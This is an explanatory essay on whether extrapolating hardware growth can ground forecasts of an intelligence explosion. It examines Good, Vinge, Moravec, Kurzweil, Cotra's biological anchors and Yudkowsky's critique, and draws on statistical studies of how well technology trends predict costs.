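# Can hardware growth ground predictions of an intelligence explosion? The case for extrapolation and the statistical objections to it

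## What is an intelligence explosion, and how could hardware growth support a prediction of one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, at an increasing pace. Writers on the subject usually expect it to end in superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many of them call it "the singularity", though they also use that word for several other things.

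Some forecasters have predicted when an intelligence explosion will happen by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, for example, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence "largely on this trend", meaning the steady improvement of hardware over the previous few decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Whether hardware growth can support such a forecast depends on exactly what the forecast claims, and hardware growth is not part of the classic argument for an intelligence explosion.

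### Good's argument, and three claims that often run together

The statistician I. J. Good remarked in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, quotes the key passage, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any person could. That machine can in turn design a better one, and as this repeats, human intelligence falls far behind.

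In a separate sentence that Vinge quotes, Good predicted that such a machine would, more probably than not, appear within the twentieth century. None did, which counts against Good as a forecaster of dates but doesn't affect his reasoning about design.

The claims that an intelligence explosion is possible, that it will happen by some date, and that it will be fast need different evidence. The possibility depends on whether machines can take over the work of improving machines. The date depends on how long people need to build the first machine that can, and the speed depends on how much each round of improvement helps the next. Chalmers separates the date from the speed in his version of the argument. He says human-level AI will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and the steps beyond it will follow "soon after", meaning within decades. Muehlhauser (2012) also separates the chance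 of human-level AI before 2100 from the chance that an explosion follows once it exists. The current terms are "timelines" for the date and "takeoff speed" for what happens afterwards, as CeSIA's textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* explains. If a hardware trend helps at all, it helps first with predicting the date.

### Doubling times, straight lines and causes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If it starts at x₀ and takes time T to double (its doubling time), then after time t it is x₀ × 2^(t/T). Small differences in T have large effects. Over ten years, a quantity grows 32-fold if its doubling time is two years, about 100-fold if it is eighteen months, and about 1,000-fold if it is one year.

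On an ordinary chart, such a curve stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. A logarithmic plot spaces the vertical axis by ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line with slope 1/T. This makes forecasting look easy, because the line reaches a level B after a time T × log₂(B/x₀). A tenfold error in B moves the date by only 3.3 doubling times. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he noted that raising his estimate of the human brain's processing power tenfold would add just three to five years to his upper bound.

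Graphs of hardware growth plot different quantities. Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Moore's law is, strictly, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, though people often use the name for all growth in computing power. Bostrom points out that Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder behind the law, was counting circuits packed into an area, and that he observed a doubling every year in 1965 and predicted a doubling every two years in 1975. For forecasting AI, Bostrom prefers to track how much computing power an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. These quantities rose together for decades, but they need not keep doing so.

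Whichever quantity the forecaster picks, extending the line is trend extrapolation, which continues a curve fitted to past data without modelling what produces the quantity. A causal model describes what produces the quantity, so a forecaster can use it to work out what happens when conditions change. For example, *Market context*, a forecasting tutorial that uses electricity-load data, describes two standard methods that project a series from its own past. Both fail at Christmas, when businesses use less power than at any other time of year. *1.4 Forecasting data and methods*, from a forecasting textbook, describes the alternative, an "explanatory model" that derives demand from things like the temperature, the strength of the economy, the population and the hour of the day. A forecaster with a model of that kind can work out what happens when offices close. Someone with several years of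 records could also learn about the Christmas drop from them, but there are no records of earlier intelligence explosions to learn from.

The roboticist Hans Moravec drew the same contrast for computing in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Let W be the world's stock of technical knowledge and V the speed of computers, and suppose that each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people do the research at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t), an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and V = −1/t, where t rises from negative values towards zero. Speed doubles between t = −1 and t = −1/2, and again by t = −1/4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and V approaches infinity as t approaches 0.

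The mixed case, in which people keep working steadily while computers contribute a growing share, is more informative for a forecaster. Here dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Well before the blow-up at t = 0, this curve is very nearly exponential. Seven doubling times before it, the curve and a true exponential differ by less than one per cent. A forecaster with noisy data from that period would fit the same exponential to both, even though only one of them explodes. The two cases differ in who does the research, which a plot of computer speed doesn't show.

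Moravec did not treat the equations as a prediction. He thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. Growth is still runaway if speed rises with the square of knowledge, but only exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge.

### The hardware argument in three steps

Put together, the case for predicting an intelligence explosion from hardware goes like this:

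1. Computing power keeps growing, and passes that of the human brain around a year that can be read off the curve.
2. Enough computing power yields human-level intelligence.
3. Human-level machine intelligence then improves itself, and superintelligence follows.

Bostrom gave separate evidence for each step of the argument. For the growth of computing power, he used Moore's law and estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar calculations. To get from computing power to intelligence, he turned to neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers routed visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and the region became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom took results like this to suggest that the cortex is a fairly general learning device, and that a programmer might need to copy only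 a few learning rules and a rough initial structure. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough to make this possible in about fifteen years. For self-improvement, he argued that AIs would help to build better AIs, that they could copy skills directly from one another, and that funding would rise sharply once they reached human level.

The trend line is evidence only for the growth of computing power. Each point on it records the speed of a machine that somebody built, and none of the machines available to Bostrom was anywhere near human-level intelligence. The brain's position on the chart is a separate estimate from biology. Where the two lines cross, a computer performs as many operations per second as the estimate assigns to a brain, but the chart doesn't show what else that computer can do.

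An early test of this came in 2005. In a postscript to his paper, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, passing Moravec's estimate for the brain, the lower of the two. He reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This does not refute the idea that computing power brings intelligence, because the higher brain estimate was still hundreds of times greater, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers got machines of that size to experiment on. But the hardware forecast had come true on the lower estimate without settling the question of intelligence. By 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

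The forecasters knew about the gap between computing power and intelligence. Bostrom, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, extends Moore's law to brain-level computing power and then writes, "This leaves the software problem." Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he predicted that intelligent machines would arrive after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Good had written in 1965 that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, presented evidence that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. If he was right, that helps the hardware argument a good deal, but the finding is about the performance of programs and could not have been drawn from hardware trends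 alone.

Once a human-level program exists, faster hardware can contribute to self-improvement, because the program thinks twice as fast on a chip that is twice as fast. Chalmers calls the runaway version of this a "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. He also quotes a short version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run at double speed, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky counts the two years as working time for the designers, whereas a plain trend line would have speed doubling every two calendar years forever. To get an explosion out of Moore's law, he had to add a claim about what causes Moore's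 law. That claim may be true, but the trend alone doesn't establish it.

Speed alone may not be enough. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

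Forecasts from hardware belong to Accelerating Change, the school he associates with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes will expect too little. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

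Vinge's Event Horizon is the idea that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is, just as knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at Deep Blue's level.

Yudkowsky placed himself in the Intelligence Explosion school, along with Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggered an average of 0.9 others, a single initial improvement would lead to about ten in total, counting the first, and the process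 would die out. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until it meets a physical limit.

Yudkowsky calls the schools "logically distinct", and one can hold without another. Hardware could keep improving for decades while human engineers did all the design work. A loop could also start on chips that had stopped getting faster, if the machines improved their own software. The loop might not involve AI, since Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces who design better ones.

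He thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim rules this out because the forecaster would have to predict what a smarter mind will do. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also rules it out, because once machines think at the speed of transistors, progress would no longer follow the old curve.

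A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by extrapolating the curve only to the first human-level machine and relying on the feedback loop after that. Vinge and Bostrom both did roughly this. The approach is consistent, but the curve's past regularity is then no evidence that the loop will start or be fast. Yudkowsky eventually dropped the curve but kept the idea of an intelligence explosion. His 1996 essay had used hardware trends to put the singularity at 2021 or earlier. Chalmers reports that by 2010 the essay was labeled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the argument behind it. Chalmers took a similar position. He thought software was the main bottleneck and hardware extrapolation a poor guide to dates, but he still took Good's argument seriously.

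## How have forecasters turned hardware curves into dates?

To get a date from a hardware curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold of computing power. Moravec had spent years building robot vision systems, so he started with the part of the nervous system whose job he knew how to program.

### Moravec's retina

In 1998 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole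 brain.

That works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He instead assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Programmers could write such a program for the retina because they knew what the retina does, but they didn't know this for most of the brain. Extending the estimate from the retina to the whole brain therefore depends on equally efficient programs existing for tasks nobody could yet describe.

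Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would take about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, so he took the result as support for his estimate. I find this a weak check, because nobody had measured what fraction of his brain Kasparov could use, and a third would also have sounded plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed.

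Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 10¹⁴ instructions per second within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. He instead forecast when enough computing to match a brain would cost about $1,000. AI programs in 1998 ran at around 500 million instructions per second, 17.6 doublings short of 10¹⁴. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Those rates give dates of 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively, and Moravec predicted the 2020s.

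Moravec had been making forecasts like this since the 1970s, and he lists them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He first counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹². For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up the retina by number of neurons, got 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach 10¹⁴ by about 2030. The 1998 forecast required a hundred times more computing per dollar than the 1988 one, but the date hardly changed because prices had started to fall faster.

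### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing speed from the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He then plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. On his fitted curve, $1,000 would buy the computing speed of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains combined around 2049.

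Kurzweil also had a theory of why the curve would continue, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He counts technology as an evolutionary process, in which each stage supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. Improvement in any single method follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But in his account engineers then switch to another method, as they had already switched from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

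He backed this up with a small causal model. Let V be computing speed per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge (V = C₁W) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed (dW/dt = C₂V). Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending, N, which grows exponentially by itself, so that dW/dt = C₂NV. Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and he calls the result double exponential growth. (The formula he prints for this case actually grows like the exponential of t², which is slower, but his equations do give a double exponential if you solve them.)

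Moravec's equations go to infinity at a definite date because he assumed that each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed, while Kurzweil assumed that it adds to speed. Moravec's mixed case showed why data on past computers can't easily settle which assumption is right.

Even if the model is right, it covers only computing. Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, but he also discussed training large neural networks and having computers read the world's literature. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his two best-known dates. He predicted that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

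Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* includes a timeline in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020 and machines match people in 2030. So Kurzweil allowed about ten years for the software, a figure that doesn't come from the hardware curve.

### Why a thousandfold error costs only fifteen years

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 200, yet their hardware dates are only a few years apart. Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months and a forecaster expects it to match the brain in 2025. If matching the brain takes 1,000 times more computing power than he estimated, computers have to double about ten more times (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which takes 15 years and moves the date to 2040. If his estimate was 1,000 times too high, the date moves to 2010.

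Extrapolators think this shows their method is robust. Kurzweil writes that even errors of orders of magnitude shift his prediction by "a relatively small number of years". If he is right, the forecast will be accurate to within a generation even if neuroscientists still disagree about what a neuron computes.

The protection does not extend to errors in the doubling time, which change the predicted wait proportionally. Computers would take 30 years to become a million times faster if their speed doubled every 18 months, and 60 years if it doubled every three years.

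Exponential growth also doesn't protect a forecast if computing power is the wrong quantity to track. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Yudkowsky compares forecasts like Moravec's to predicting human-level AI for the year in which computers run on 20 watts. Someone could calculate that year quite precisely, and a bad measurement of the brain's wattage might hardly change it, but it wouldn't tell anyone when a computer will think. The date shifts so little because of the arithmetic of exponential growth, which is the same for any exponentially growing quantity, relevant or not.

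A milder version of this problem affects Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. They estimated how fast a brain runs, in operations per second. But developers today have to train a model before they can run it, and training is measured in total operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 32 years to do that. Moravec partly foresaw this and expected factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, which would cut GPT-3's training to 12 days. But his dates are for the arrival of the cheap machine that runs the finished program.

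### How the hardware dates turned out

Several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, about when Moravec expected. In 2004, Virginia Tech reached that speed for about six million dollars by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ a year later, but ran at about a quarter of the 10¹⁵ that Kurzweil had expected.

Cheap computers improved less steadily. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes a later version of Moravec's scale, on which a personal computer of 2008 roughly matches 0.1 gram of brain, or about 7 × 10⁹ instructions per second. That is about 13 times what AI programs had in 1998, whereas doubling every year would have given a 1,000-fold increase.

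Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, later made up much of the shortfall. Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer card that cost about $1,600 at its launch in 2022, at roughly 8 × 10¹³ standard-precision operations per second. Moravec's forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by 2030 therefore looks about right. Kurzweil's forecast of 2 × 10¹⁶ for 2023 was too high by a factor of several hundred. The card runs several times faster at lower precision, but that is still short of Kurzweil's figure.

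Blue Gene/L brought no breakthrough in general AI, but Moravec hadn't predicted one. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after he expected them to be cheap. His 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that rising water slowly floods. Arithmetic was flooded first, chess and theorem proving were next, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction would be last.

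In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This fits the timing of Moravec's forecast better than its mechanism. Cheap hardware with roughly the brain's computing power and very capable AI came within a few years of each other, but the AI came from data centres, after training runs that no $1,000 computer could do in a lifetime.

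Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 could still come true, and it looks far less outlandish than when he first made it. Some of his intermediate predictions have failed. In the Computerwoche timeline, computers can simulate an entire human brain by 2025, but nobody has done this. Developers built their software by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which was one of the routes he listed, and did not use brain scanning, the route he considered most compelling.

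### Cotra counts the training

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked for comments on the forecast and described its numbers as "very much in flux".

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives her reasons for treating compute as the main constraint. Many successful algorithms were decades old and had become competitive only when researchers got more compute. Training compute had also grown about ten-billionfold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. These facts about machine learning make her starting point stronger than Moravec's or Kurzweil's.

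Ajeya Cotra didn't know how much compute a transformative model would need, so she divided her probability among six estimates, called "biological anchors", each based on a different idea of what it took to produce a human mind.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
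| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% of the probability covers the chance that all six anchors are far too low. Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, in her view, was the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

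The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, or about 65 years of growth with an 18-month doubling time. So working on a logarithmic scale reduces the effect of measurement errors on the forecast date, but not nearly enough to make up for not knowing which quantity to measure.

To turn compute into dates, Cotra extrapolated three trends. As algorithms improved, the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. Together these gave roughly an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

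### The parameter that went wrong

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at around 15%. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model's forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of them with Epoch AI's data. The comparison tracks "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

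Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were nearly right, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% she expected. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The compute needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models because researchers could not yet aim at one directly, as they can at a narrow benchmark. Alexander argues that she underestimated progress because matching AlexNet was an easy target by then, and progress on hard tasks is much faster. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other.

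The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP. Constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in roughly 21 years, by 2041, while 10.7-fold growth would take roughly 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's own median was later, partly because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

Alexander thinks that correcting one or two growth rates would have made the forecast look prescient, and that the anchors held up well. He notes that dropping all of them except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. I'd be more careful about the anchors, because the compute threshold, unlike the growth rates, hasn't been checked against data. Nobody has trained a model that everyone agrees is transformative and measured how much compute it took. Alexander is judging the threshold partly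 by a subjective sense of how far AI has left to go.

Cotra assumed that machine learning was 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a further objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who observed that she got this estimate partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

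### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The dialogue opens with an imaginary Moravec predicting in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. This is unfair to the real Moravec. Readers pointed out that he expected a giant machine to match the brain in 2010, and that his book put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028.

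Yudkowsky's general argument is that you can't infer the resources an engineer needs from those a brain uses, because the engineer will be doing something different. Someone who understands intelligence poorly may need vastly more compute than a brain, and someone who finds a better method needs less. Cotra's defenders could answer that her estimate is still useful as a soft upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would probably find a new paradigm well before then, making the estimate too late even as an upper limit. He was happy to predict that human-level AI would come eventually, but he thought almost nobody can time a new invention, at least until it is about two years away.

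One objection is that such forecasts always put AI 30 years off. In a paraphrase of the exchange in *Bio Anchors*, Open Philanthropy replies that its method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had applied it in earlier years. That shows the date wasn't simply moving back as time passed, but not that it was right, and Cotra soon changed it.

A reviewer of Cotra's draft offered a better defence, comparing her framework to a climate model and simple extrapolation to drawing a line through past temperatures. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can build that assumption into the framework and get a later date. One defender recalled entering his own numbers and getting a median of around 2030. A critic asked what good the method was if it could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suspected that people start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match. The defender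 said that playing with the model had changed his intuition.

I think both of them have a point. A model like Cotra's makes people say exactly where they disagree, which is how Crox could later find the bad parameter. But people still have to supply the parameters themselves, and in 2020 there was little sign in Cotra's model of how much its results depended on the one she had studied least.

By 2026 Yudkowsky looked right that 2050 was too late, but it is less clear whether he was right about the reason. Alexander says no new paradigm has arrived and AI got faster within the old one. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) disagrees, citing test-time compute (letting a model work longer on each question). OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less than ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before, so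 something other than bigger training runs was driving progress. A commenter answered that test-time compute gave a one-off boost worth about two years and soon costs more than hiring people.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* also explains why averaging the anchors might not help. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If you multiply five numbers that are each off by about a factor of two, the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this only works if every number is roughly right and the method that produced them has some connection to the thing being estimated. An anchor made up mostly of nematodes is a reason to doubt the method, and therefore the other anchors, even if leaving it out barely changes the average.

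## How far ahead can a hardware trend be projected?

The hardware argument starts from the claim that computing power will keep growing along its past curve. Researchers have tested simple extrapolation on dozens of technologies, and it is usually much more accurate than Kurzweil's curve for $1,000 computers, which overshot by a factor of several hundred in about twenty years.

### How well simple trends have predicted costs

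For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. They picked a date in the past, fitted a rule to the data before it, and checked the rule's forecasts against the data after it. This method, called hindcasting, is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because the later data can't influence the fit.

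Nagy and colleagues tested six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, it falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

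The errors were larger for forecasts further ahead. Nagy and colleagues used solar prices up to 2009 and Moore's rule to forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The range widens from a factor of two either way after eleven years to a factor of about five after twenty-one.

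Nagy and colleagues found exponential but slower improvement in many industries outside information technology, where Bill Gates had called it rare. This supports extrapolation, because a trend found in chemicals and energy as well as chips is less likely to be an accident of the computer industry.

Moore's and Wright's laws give nearly the same forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, and cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −w, then cost falls exponentially over time at the rate w × g, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. So it is hard to tell from the historical record whether costs fall because time passes or because factories make more.

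The difference matters if production stops growing. Under Moore's law, costs keep falling at the old rate, but under Wright's law they fall more slowly, because a factory with constant yearly output takes ever longer to double its cumulative total. Nagy and colleagues had few technologies whose production had shrunk much, so their data contain little evidence about what happens to costs when it does. If Wright's law holds, a forecaster who extends the price trend of computing for another twenty years is also assuming that demand for chips will keep growing.

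### Error bars for a hardware forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such a forecast should be. They model cost as a random walk with drift. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes memory chips 20% dearer one year, the forecaster starts from the higher price and doesn't expect it to return to the old line.

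To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and adds that average τ times to the latest value. The shocks of the next τ years pile up, which contributes a variance of σ²τ. The average is also only an estimate of the true drift, with a variance of σ²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which contributes σ²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore about

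σ²(τ + τ²/m)

with a further correction that matters only when m is small.

Suppose that computing power per dollar grows by 0.35 a year in natural logarithms, doubling about every two years. Suppose also that σ is 0.2 and the record covers 40 years. A forecast 20 years ahead then has a variance of 0.04 × (20 + 10) = 1.2, and a standard deviation of about 1.1. The central forecast is 1,100-fold growth, and one standard deviation either way is a factor of e^1.1, or about 3. Dividing 1.1 by 0.35 gives a date error of about three years.

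Forecasts from short records are much less accurate. With 5 years of data instead of 40, the bracket rises from 30 to 100 and the date error rises to nearly six years, even before the small-sample correction. Moravec got his earliest date, 2016, by extending the one-year doubling time of the late 1990s, but personal computers fell far behind that pace within a decade.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. They made more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. The average squared error grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but was about twice as large. They attribute the excess to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of fast progress tends to follow another. Allowing for this raises the error in the example above from a factor of 3 to about 4.4, or, in time, from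 three years to just over four. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

Putting their estimates for four technologies into the corrected formula gives these errors for a forecast 20 years ahead:

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Noise (σ) | Error in cost (one standard deviation) | Error in date |
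|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 6 | 3.6 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | factor of 18 | 6.4 years |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | factor of 16 | 4.8 years |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 3 | 12 years |

Solar panels have the smallest error in cost but the largest in date, because their price falls slowly. Chips improve so fast that an eighteenfold error in cost equals only about six years of progress. This is good evidence for the extrapolators' view that they can predict a hardware date two decades ahead to within a few years.

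Kurzweil's forecast was off by about three standard deviations on the transistor figures. But he projected a rising growth rate, whereas the forecast from a random walk with drift grows at the past average rate.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. Their central estimate has the price falling by about 10% a year, to roughly 27 cents in 2024. Wholesale prices that year were around 10 cents, so the price fell much faster than they estimated, though the result was still within two standard deviations.

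### When the process changes

These tests make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies after seeing the whole record. The 13 they left out include crude oil, which had no downward trend, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Somebody forecasting the cost of nuclear power in 1960 couldn't have known to leave it out. The selection matters less for computers, which undoubtedly improved for decades, but a sample of technologies that improved steadily will contain too few that improved for a while and then stopped.

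The error bars also hold only if the same process continues. Processor clock speed, which sets how many steps a chip can take in a second, is an example of a trend that did not continue. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 760-fold rise in 26 years. At that rate, clock speeds would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

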